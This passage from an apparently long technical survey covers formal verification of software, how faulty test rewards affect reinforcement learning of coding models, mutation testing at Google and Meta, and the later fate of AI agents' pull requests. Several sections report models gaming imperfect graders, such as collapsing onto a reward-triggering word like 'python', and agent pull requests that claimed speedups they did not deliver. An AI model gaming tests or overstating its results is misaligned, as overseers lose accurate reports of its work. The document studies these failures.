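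A 64 MB input has about 500 million bits, so no amount of testing could cover every possible input. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Nobody has to read those lines because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, the proof checker is small and itself verified, which makes it almost impossible to get an invalid proof accepted. If a language model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it. Unlike a passing test suite, a proof therefore meets both requirements for a certificate, but only for the exact claim it proves.

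For these libraries, the claim leaves a lot out:

- **Other uses of the library.** The 239 proofs cover what the fuzz tests call, and a library may have many more functions.
- **Other conditions.** The model assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a program with no separately loaded parts. It describes Linux and a RISC-V processor, so a fault in real hardware is outside it.
- **Other versions.** Claude patched some libraries before it could prove anything about them. Those proofs don't apply to the unpatched code, or to the same code compiled for a different processor.
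- **Wrong answers.** A program can exit normally after computing the wrong result.

The last omission matters most for judging correctness. The February function that returns 28 for every year never crashes, so it would satisfy a claim of this kind. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the related point that logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

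As Keles points out, one advantage of proving facts about the compiled program instead of the source code is that nobody has to trust the compiler. Testing with Csmith showed how often compilers are wrong. The proofs still depend on the descriptions of the processor and Linux being correct.

### Rewrites and their specifications

To prove that a program gives the right answers, someone first has to state what the right answers are. If the program is a rewrite, the original can supply them. Theorem's *lf-lean* applies this to translations between two proof languages, Rocq and Lean. People write a generator once, and it produces the correctness statement that each translated piece has to satisfy. A published standard can also define the right answers. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the official description of zlib, a common compression format. *who watches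 the watchers* describes a new zlib implementation that ten agents wrote and verified without human help.

The same project by Anthropic and Theorem produced a new interpreter for part of the Python language, written in Rust, with a proof that it follows the rules of CPython, the standard interpreter. Both interpreters then ran more than 1.7 million random programs, agreeing on 99.95% of them and differing on about 850. OpenNET describes these differences as known edge cases. A proof can only refer to a written account of CPython's rules, so running CPython itself was a useful check on that account. Because the programs were random, the theoretical bound on failure rates applies, but only to programs like those the generator produces.

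### When the specification is wrong

Suppose someone specifies the February function by the rule that February has 29 days in every year divisible by 4. A program that follows this rule can be proved correct against the specification for all years, but it is wrong for 2100. The true calendar function can't be proved correct because it violates the specification. A wrong specification therefore causes both false positives and false negatives, as a wrong expected value in a test does, but it affects every input the rule gets wrong.

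A specification can also be empty. A statement about every year that is both before 2000 and after 2100 holds for any function, since there are no such years. The proof checker accepts a proof of it because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement, not whether the statement matches what the author meant.

Yang, Chen and colleagues found a mild case of an incomplete specification when they tested CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the source program. Their test generator, Csmith, found none of the errors in CompCert's verified optimisation stages that it had found in every other compiler. But CompCert sometimes produced instructions containing numbers too large for a PowerPC processor, because the formal description of the processor omitted the limit. The proof was valid for the processor as described. The assembler rejected these instructions,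 so users would have seen an error message rather than a wrong result.

A specification can cover security properties as well as the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol for the machine code of its reference implementation. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the checker assumes are correct.

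Those 26,000 lines are a small fraction of the proof, but they are still a lot to read carefully, and a mistake in them could invalidate the guarantee. Tolmach and Klaus, writing for a company that verifies software, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to choosing the specification and the model. Keles expects this to be hardest for the parts of software closest to the user. The required behaviour of a database is fairly easy to express mathematically, while that of a user interface depends partly on taste.

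## Training experiments with faulty test rewards

Faulty tests can change what a model learns to write when developers train it on test results. Researchers have measured this by training copies of the same model with better and worse rewards. In the only controlled experiment on repository tasks, removing tests that reject correct patches improved the trained model. Experiments on tests that accept wrong patches found effects ranging from undetectable to several percentage points.

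### How a model learns from test results

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common method of reinforcement learning from test results. It repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, often eight. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The training program runs the tests on each attempt and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.
3. It compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage.
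4. It adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, gives the formula for the third step:

```text
advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)
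```

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model writes the February function eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. The table shows how false positives change such a group:

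| Attempts | Which ones pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 6 wrong | The 2 correct ones | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 correct, 6 wrong | The 2 correct ones and 1 wrong one | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 8 wrong | None | | 0 |
| 8 wrong | 1 wrong one | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 7 correct, 1 wrong | The 7 correct ones | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 7 correct, 1 wrong | All 8 | 0 | |

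If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. Some versions of GRPO discard these groups of attempts.

When one wrong attempt passes alongside two correct ones, training reinforces all three equally, and the correct ones get about a quarter less reinforcement than if the wrong one had failed. A false positive does more damage when no attempt is correct. The model would otherwise have learned nothing from the group, but the false positive gives the wrong attempt an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. In the last row, a false positive removes a useful training signal, because the only wrong attempt no longer receives a strong penalty.

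False negatives distort the comparison too. If the tests accept one correct attempt and reject another, the accepted one gets +2.65 and the rejected one −0.38. Training then favours whatever distinguishes the accepted attempt, which may be only a function name.

### Random errors

The effect of such errors over a whole training run depends on whether they are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on the task and the answer's content, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid such errors. Test suites mostly make systematic errors, because they accept the same wrong program every time.

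Random errors are easier to analyse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a threshold from two rates:

```text
J = share of correct attempts that pass − share of wrong attempts that pass
```

If J is above 0, correct attempts earn more on average than wrong ones and the wrong kinds of answer die out, but if J is below 0, wrong answers take over. Tests that accept 95% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones have a J of 0.75, well above 0. In this theory, test errors that leave J positive slow learning but don't change the final result. Rad, Filom and colleagues tested the theory by training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the tests' verdicts.

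Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training tolerates. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 short Python exercises from MBPP. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results in a group with probability p, turning passes into fails and fails into passes. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so an attempt's advantage is on average (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At p = 20%, a correct attempt whose advantage should be +1.73 gets +1.73 80% of the time and −1.73 the other 20%, for an average of +1.04. The model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

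At error rates up to 20%, the trained models scored within one percentage point of models trained without errors. They scored about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. These results are imprecise because Plesner and colleagues evaluated the models on only 90 problems. At an error rate of 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

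The pattern of errors mattered as well as the rate. At a 10% error rate, inverting whole groups left the final score almost unchanged, at 0.883 against 0.884 without errors. Inverting single attempts lowered it to 0.863 and inverting single test results to 0.852, though each of these figures comes from only two runs. GRPO learns by comparing attempts within a group, and errors within a group change which attempts look better.

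Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, and they point out that this doesn't represent a grader with lasting blind spots. They came closer in another experiment, where they replaced the tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. A judge with 30 billion parameters led to a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 when they ran the tests. A judge with 4 billion parameters led to a best score of 0.704, and its ratings kept rising while the model's true score fell. They used each judge to train only one model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

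### Systematic errors: delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors in a setting where they could control them completely. The task was to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check the answers exactly, so the only mistakes in the reward were those the researchers added. They trained two models for 500 steps (a step is one round of attempts and adjustments) and then tested them on new sums:

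| Mistake in the reward | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting symbol | 93.0% | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% |
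| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models stopped using the rejected format and then learned normally. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese. But a model can recover only if it can find correct answers that the grader accepts, so it can't learn from a subject area where the grader rejects everything.

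Accepting nearly right answers led to a plateau. After about 50 steps, almost every attempt earned a reward, so the rewards within most groups were equal and the model learned nothing more from those groups. Rewarding answers that began with "Certainly" also led to a plateau, because a model can begin with that word and still do the sum correctly.

Rewarding the word "python" led to a collapse in which the models began to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that answers containing a phrase would have under a correct grader. Common phrases with a negative average advantage usually led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear without doing harm. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", so rewarding the word had no effect on it.

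The grader's overall error rate predicted the final results poorly. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse final results. The one-sided reward pushed the models towards answers that were consistently too high or too low. Developers therefore can't use the value of J at the start of training to judge whether a systematic error is safe.

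These results held for a model with 32 billion parameters, so they aren't limited to small models. They may still overstate the danger of weak tests, because a single word earned a reward on every sum, whereas the gaps in a test suite differ from task to task. For example, a program that exploits a missing test for the year 2100 wouldn't earn a reward on a task about PostgreSQL passwords.

### Training with about 3 or about 105 tests per task

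Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false positives that occur naturally in MBPP's widely used test suite. MBPP has an average of 3.1 tests per exercise, and EvalPlus provides another 105.4 per exercise. Zhang trained two copies of a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 exercises, rewarding one using the original tests and the other using the EvalPlus tests alone. Everything else was identical, and Zhang repeated the comparison five times with different random choices.

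After 400 steps, Zhang tested both versions on 292 other exercises, using the larger test suite for both. The version trained with more tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the exercises. The upper bound on this difference, at 95% confidence, is 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

During training, the model trained with the original tests received 8.37 points more reward than the one trained with the larger suite, but the two showed no measurable difference in skill on new exercises. Judged by training reward, the model with the weaker original tests would have looked clearly better.

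Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that had passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Only 47.57% were genuinely wrong. Most of the rest failed because of a mistake in the EvalPlus tests, an input that the exercise didn't allow, a different convention or a time limit. The estimate depends on the rules for classifying failures, and it fell twice from an initial 68.84% as Zhang refined them. The wrong attempts are also concentrated in certain exercises, so the true figure could plausibly be from 36% to 60%.

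About 12% of groups with at least one pass contained only false positives, the case in the fourth row of the earlier table, so all the reinforcement in those groups went to programs that failed the larger suite. Even so, the share of false positives among rewarded attempts didn't grow over the 400 steps.

Zhang's explanation is that training rewarded mistakes the model was already making. Untrained models wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. The programs varied widely, and on the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single text or habit to reinforce, unlike in the experiments with "python". When correct and wrong programs passed in the same group, they also earned the same reward, so training did not favor the wrong ones.

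Two other small models, one from DeepSeek and one from Meta, showed similar patterns during training. Zhang trained both for 800 steps in a further experiment and again found no growth in false positives. The experiment was sensitive enough for this result to be informative about the DeepSeek model, but it would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points in the Meta model.

A developer can find most of the exercises with weak tests before training. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each exercise 16 times and counted how many passing attempts failed the larger suite. This flagged 77 of the 250 exercises. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts on these exercises were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The method works only where a stronger test suite is available.

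The small difference on new exercises is reassuring only for training of this kind. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, wrote short functions and trained for a few hundred steps. They also didn't improve much, with the first model gaining 1.6 to 2.9 points depending on the test collection and version. With a total gain of around two points, a difference at the upper bound of 0.75 would mean that the model lost more than a third of its possible improvement to weak tests.

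### The SWE-Gym audit

SWE-Gym contains 2,438 training tasks made from GitHub issues in the same way as SWE-bench. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of test error in these tasks and then measured how the errors affected training.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined every check in the fail-to-pass tests to find tests that reject correct patches. When a check seemed to require something that neither the issue nor the code revealed, an agent wrote a different fix that followed the issue, and a program ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had tests that rejected such a fix.

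In one task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the program must raise an error when a user removes a permission that doesn't exist. The test also requires the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource." The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added the message to the task text, the model passed seven of eight.

The 55% is much higher than the shares that audits found in SWE-bench Verified, but people had already screened those tasks for unfair tests. It may be somewhat too high, because when two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspicious checks without seeing the models' verdicts, they agreed on only 33 that the text and code left the required detail open.

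To find false positives, the two models labelled 1,854 distinct patches that had passed the tests. A patch counted as wrong only if both models labelled it wrong and a script showed that it broke something the original code did correctly. By this rule, 26.1% were wrong. The true share could be considerably higher, because another 37.3% remained undetermined and the rule doesn't count a patch as wrong for fixing only part of the issue.

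### Which errors affect the model

Tasks that a model never solves often have tests that reject correct fixes. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those that the base model failed eight times out of eight had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers often assume that tasks a model never solves are too hard and drop them, which also removes many faulty tests.

But the unfair tests did little harm to the model and mostly wasted computing time. When every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. Unsolved tasks with unfair tests made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups with unequal rewards.

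Unfair tests affect learning only in tasks that the model sometimes solves. Tasks with unfair tests supplied 19.5% of the groups of attempts with unequal rewards. One such task is to make the pandas library warn users that it will stop accepting a certain kind of input. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of the wording, so training rewarded the model for guessing or remembering a sentence.

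Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained the base model on four sets of 512 tasks, three times each. One set contained original tasks. A second replaced the unsolved tasks with ones the model sometimes solved. A third contained only tasks that had survived the audit, some with repaired texts. The fourth added new tests for false positives to the third:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
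|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without unsolved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with new tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than training on the original tasks. The two sets were the same size and about equally difficult, so neither size nor difficulty explains the gain. Replacing unsolved tasks did not have the same benefit.

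The result is encouraging but rests on three runs per task set. On each benchmark, the best run with original tasks beat the worst run with audited tasks. When scores are averaged over both benchmarks, all three audited runs beat all three original runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the sets were equally good. The gain could come from fewer misleading rewards or from more hard tasks that the model could eventually solve, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

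### Why better tests made no visible difference

The new tests for false positives changed the scores by −0.1 and +1.1 points, both well within the variation between runs. They lowered the reward during training by about 13 points on the tasks that had them. But when Zhang, Xu and colleagues applied the same tests to patches from the model trained without them, that model's reward fell by about as much. The model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 to 1.8 points more often than the other model, so it had barely learned to avoid the mistakes they were meant to catch.

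This is weak evidence that false positives are harmless, because the improvement to the tests was small. Only 143 of the 512 tasks got new tests, which caught about a quarter of the false positives. Another 81 tasks had known false positives but got no new tests. For most of them, the researchers had no correct patch apart from the reference fix, so they couldn't check that a new test was fair. These may well be the tasks where false positives harm training most, since all of the base model's passing patches were wrong.

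The final scores also depend on the benchmarks' own tests, which some wrong patches pass. If the new tests had led the model to write fewer such patches, these scores would not have shown it. Zhang's experiment on short exercises avoids this problem by grading both versions with the larger suite.

### Filtering tasks and strengthening tests

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's language models, describes an agent it uses to filter training tasks. The agent explores each project and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The second judgment was harder. The version of the agent that also saw the reference fix made it with 76% precision and 87% recall against human labels, so about a quarter of its positive verdicts were wrong.

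The filter increased the share of good tasks while leaving a large pool for training. Tasks that a model never solved were again much more likely to be low-quality. Training on the filtered tasks improved scores on SWE-Bench Pro and a multi-language version of SWE-bench, but not noticeably on SWE-bench Verified. The filter removes unclear instructions as well as tests that are too strict or too loose, so the gains can't be credited to any one of these changes. Models can also learn to game their tests, and no filter applied only to tasks before training can rule this out.

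Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger rewards more directly in *Arctic-SWE*. They began with 17,861 tasks from three public collections, all with confirmed fail-to-pass tests. An agent then used each task's issue text to try to write a plausible but wrong patch. Such a patch passed the tests on 5,351 tasks (30%).

They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of them, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. With the stronger tests, the model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. With the original tests, its best score in 350 steps was 55.5%. The model trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every step they compared.

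A difference of at least 3.6 points is large, but it seems to come from one run of each kind. In the SWE-Gym experiment, repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of one to two points, so two single runs can differ by a few points by chance.

The training program's removal of solved tasks may also have contributed. The program permanently removed a task once all eight attempts passed. With weak tests, some of those passes were false, so it removed tasks that the model had not learned to solve. After 250 steps, it had removed 40.9% of tasks when training used the original tests and 29.0% when training used the stronger ones. Stronger tests may therefore have helped partly by keeping useful tasks in training, and a developer could get some of that benefit by removing tasks less readily.

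In the same project, a model also learned a lot from imperfect tests. Qwen3.5-4B improved from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 3,606 unmodified tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection whose released training data contained some wrong fixes. Most of the work behind this improvement went into stabilizing training. A later run on 7,500 checked tasks reached 65.0%. However, the two models tied at 38.3% on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, and the model trained on checked tasks scored slightly lower on the repaired version, 59.7% compared with 60.5%. The runs also differed in other settings, and the researchers had used SWE-bench Verified to choose which version of each model to keep.

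### Small effects or small experiments

Three of these experiments changed how well the tests catch wrong programs and kept the tasks the same:

| | Zhang | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 1.5 billion | 9 billion | 4 billion |
| Tasks | Short functions | Changes to whole projects | Changes to whole projects |
| Tasks with stronger tests | 250 of 250, of which 77 had known gaps | 143 of 512 | 4,889 of 4,889, all with known gaps |
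| Runs of each kind | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Gain from stronger tests (percentage points) | 0.2 | −0.1 and 1.1 | At least 3.6 |
| Tests used for the final score | Stronger tests | The benchmarks' own tests | The benchmark's own tests |

The largest gain came from the mid-sized model, so model size alone doesn't explain the differences. They fit better with the share of tasks that had known gaps in their tests and received stronger ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues selected tasks whose tests had already accepted a wrong patch, so nearly every task could have misled the model. In the other two experiments, most tasks either had sound tests already or kept their original ones. If this share explains the differences, the results would be compatible, because false positives would do little harm when they affect a minority of tasks and more when they affect most. But the only large effect comes from the experiment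 with the fewest runs, so chance could still account for much of the pattern.

False positives may also matter more in longer training or with stronger models. A model that fails most tasks can improve a lot with any reward that favours correct patches, even if it also rewards some wrong ones. Once the model solves most tasks, a larger share of its remaining mistakes may be ones the tests miss, and groups in which every patch passes provide no training signal. None of the three experiments trained a model long enough, or on hard enough tasks with a reliable enough final check, to observe this stage.

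The experiments with "Certainly" and "python" suggest looking for a habit that earns false rewards across many tasks. In ordinary programming, one such habit might be handling only the case described in the issue, because tests often skip neighbouring cases. The model trained on audited SWE-Gym tasks showed no sign of such a habit growing. Eighty steps of rewards from the original tests made it better at passing them. Throughout training, on the tasks for which the researchers had written new tests, those tests rejected about 19% of the patches that passed the original ones, so passing the original tests became no more reliable as a sign of correctness on those tasks.

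## Faults that tests catch and miss in everyday development

In working software projects, the faults that tests miss turn up later as bug reports, repairs or reverted code. Researchers can trace such a fault to the change that introduced it and ask whether a better test would have caught it. Counts of missed faults tend to be too low because they include only faults that somebody noticed and recorded.

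### Mutants in code review at Google

Google has used mutation testing since 2014, and *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes its effects. When a developer submits a change for review, the system plants small faults, called mutants, in the changed lines and runs the tests. Any mutant the tests miss appears in the review next to the code. The reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a test, and the developer can click "Not useful".

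The system doesn't calculate a mutation score, because developers can't tell from a percentage which test to write. It makes at most one mutant per line, skips lines that no test runs, and shows no more than seven mutants per file. It also filters out mutants that nobody would want a test for, such as a deleted logging statement. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), developers at first judged 85% of the reported mutants unproductive. A Facebook paper, *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), cites a later Google figure, that about 75% of reported mutants were useful.

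Petrović and colleagues compared about 660,000 changes reviewed with mutants to 8.8 million from projects that used only coverage. In the median change, developers edited one block of test code during the review if they saw mutants and none if they saw only coverage. The more often mutants had been shown in a file, the more test code accompanied later changes to it, and the fewer new mutants survived its tests.

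Teams choose whether to turn the system on, so those that do may care more about testing anyway. That difference doesn't easily explain why test code grew over time, since the coverage projects showed no such growth. But two of the four authors work at Google and helped build the system.

### Bugs that a mutant would have flagged

Petrović and colleagues also studied 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had recently fixed. They generated mutants in the lines that each fix changed, then looked for a mutant that the tests missed before the fix and caught once the developers added new tests. They found one for 1,043 bugs (70%), close to the 73% that Just and colleagues found for faults in open-source Java programs. The existing tests already ran the code, so measuring coverage would not have exposed the gap in the tests.

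A warning of this kind might not have prevented the bug. Suppose the only test of the February function checks 2023. That test doesn't kill a mutant that never returns 29, and a developer who sees this adds a test for 2024. The new test kills the mutant, but the function is still wrong for 2100. If the fix comes with tests for 2100 and 2000, the test for 2000 also kills the mutant, so this bug would count towards the 70%. The analysis covers only changes that fixed bugs, so it can't show how often harmless code produces the same warning.

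The researchers read a sample of 50 bugs from the remaining 30%. Stronger or additional mutation operators might have helped with 27 of them. The other 23 had no obvious operator, and included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in a higher-level specification.

### Tests that Meta aims at one kind of fault

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* describes a system in which language models write both the mutants and the tests. The model reads about an earlier privacy bug and writes a similar bug into another part of the code. If the existing tests miss it, the model writes a test that should catch it. The system keeps the test only if it passes consistently on the current code and fails on the faulty version.

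This produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes (units of code). Engineers reviewed 191 and accepted 73%, with rates of 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp, perhaps because the teams have different habits. They considered only 36% of the tests possibly or definitely relevant to privacy, but accepted many of the others because they covered an awkward corner case or code that no test had run before. Engineers' willingness to keep a test doesn't show how many real bugs the tests will catch, since the model generated all the faults.

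### Tests meant to fail

A test that passes today can catch only future mistakes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls this a hardening test. A catching test, by contrast, should fail on the change under review, before it reaches users. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) report on Meta's use of such tests in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*. The more successful of their two methods has three steps:

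1. A model reads the change with its title and summary, infers its purpose and lists ways it could go wrong.
2. The model adds these mistakes to the old code, then writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the altered copies.
3. The system runs the tests on the new code. A failure means that the change altered some behaviour, which may be a bug or exactly what the developer intended.

This method produced a failing test for 7.9% of the changes it examined, compared with 3.6% for the best method that did not use the change. Most failures were false alarms, for example because a test required items to be in a particular order or contained a faulty stand-in for another component. Language models and fixed rules filtered the failures, and people then chose which ones to raise with engineers.

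In September and October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a real fault, and four of these faults would have caused serious failures. Even after filtering, about four in five messages were false alarms. With so few cases, the true share of messages that point to real faults could be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Engineers could deal with a false alarm in a few minutes, because each message described the altered behaviour and they only had to say whether it was intended.

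Becker and colleagues deliberately chose high-risk changes, so ordinary ones would probably yield fewer serious faults. Their new tests caught eight real faults that the existing checks had missed. They do not report how many faults the new tests missed in the same changes, so the share that these tests catch is unknown.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs of the same code and fails on others. Its failures can block a correct change. The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test, which *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) describes as expensive at scale.

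*Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) ran the test suites of Java projects 30 times on each of 2,162 versions. Seven versions (0.32%) had intermittent failures after passing an initial check, and one of them failed in 5 of its 30 runs. All seven came from two projects, so the rate elsewhere could be very different. The rate should also rise with the number of tests. If each of 1,000 tests fails at random once in 10,000 runs, about one in ten runs of the whole suite will fail.

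Rerunning failed tests also lets some faulty changes through. If a timing fault makes a test fail one time in six, a change with that fault will pass 35 times out of 36 when one rerun is allowed. Investigating the failure instead takes time. In a survey for *FlakyGuard* (2025), a tool that repairs flaky tests, 8 of 19 developers estimated that each repair saved them at least a day.

### Coverage and bugs found after release

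*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study of 100 open-source Java projects by Kochhar and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between a project's test coverage and its number of post-release bugs, even after dividing the bugs by the program's size or complexity. They found a moderate negative correlation when they divided coverage by complexity instead. But complex programs tend to have more bugs and would also score lower on this ratio, so the correlation could appear even if coverage had no effect.

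Mockus and colleagues, by contrast, found in two case studies that higher coverage went with better quality, according to *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026).

Such comparisons are difficult because projects differ in more than coverage. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) gives the example of two files with 50% coverage, one of 1,000 lines and one of 100. The longer file will probably have more defects. A popular project may also have both better tests and more users to report its bugs, which would hide any benefit of the tests.

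### Pull requests by AI agents

*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. They came from the AIDev dataset and were limited to projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks). The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. For four of the five agents, maintainers merged pull requests with and without tests at similar rates. For Devin, they merged 44% of those with tests and 61% of those without. Pull requests with tests were also much larger, which may explain the difference. The study did not assess the quality of the tests.

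In projects with at least 500 stars, maintainers merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents (61%), according to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites evidence that maintainers accept pull requests from agents less often than those from humans in the same projects.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make programs faster or less wasteful. Only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark. To check whether merged fixes delivered the promised improvement, the researchers re-ran 30 that had changed a test. Eighteen did, three delivered less than promised, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't check, though some of those differences may be harmless.

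The decision to merge had more to do with the project than with the tests. Maintainers accepted 84% of these fixes in projects that had merged over 90% of their earlier agent pull requests, and 33% in projects that had merged at most 40% of theirs.

### What happens after the merge

Several studies have followed agents' code after the merge and compared it with human code:

| Study | What it counts | Agents | Humans |
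|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | Merged pull requests that need a verified fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines that a bug fix changes within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Kraishan, for Codex | Merged pull requests followed by a revert within 90 days | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan, for Devin | The same | 14.5% | 11.5% |

*Who Finishes the Job?* counts a later pull request as a fix only if it repairs something the first one introduced. A language model made most of these judgments, and people who checked a sample of the fixes it identified agreed with 90% of them. Half of the fixes arrived within a week.

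*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every added line in 182 projects. Lines written by agents received corrective changes at a 49% higher rate than lines written by humans, though the uncertainty is large (5% to 112%). The overall rate of changes was about the same for both.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that developers reverted pull requests from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code about as often as human ones. The measure is rough because it searches for revert messages among later commits (saved changes) to the file that the pull request changed most. It can miss a rewrite that isn't labelled as a revert, and it can count the reversal of someone else's work, which may be why the rates are so high. By contrast, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted only 1.1% of Claude Code's commits,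 a rate 32% lower than for human commits. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to introduce a bug that someone later fixed.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that estimates of who does the later work on AI-written code depend on what researchers measure. One study it describes found that humans do about 83% of the maintenance on files written by AI. But in *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote a change also wrote 70% of the verified fixes. Both can be true, because most later work on a file isn't a repair of the original change.

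These tasks weren't assigned at random, so developers may give agents simpler work than they do themselves, which would make agents look better. Some of the "human" code also probably contains AI suggestions. In the full dataset of *Who Finishes the Job?*, 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, which is lower than most of the error rates from re-testing patches on SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers may have lowered the rate by stopping some faulty changes before the merge, but the rate also leaves out faults that no user has run into yet.

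*Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 61% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review, so tests are sometimes the only check before a merge. Xia and Miller found that developers replaced agents' code more often, relative to human code, in projects that merged more changes without review. They found no clear association between this relative replacement rate and the share of changed files that were tests.

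### Tests written from faulty code

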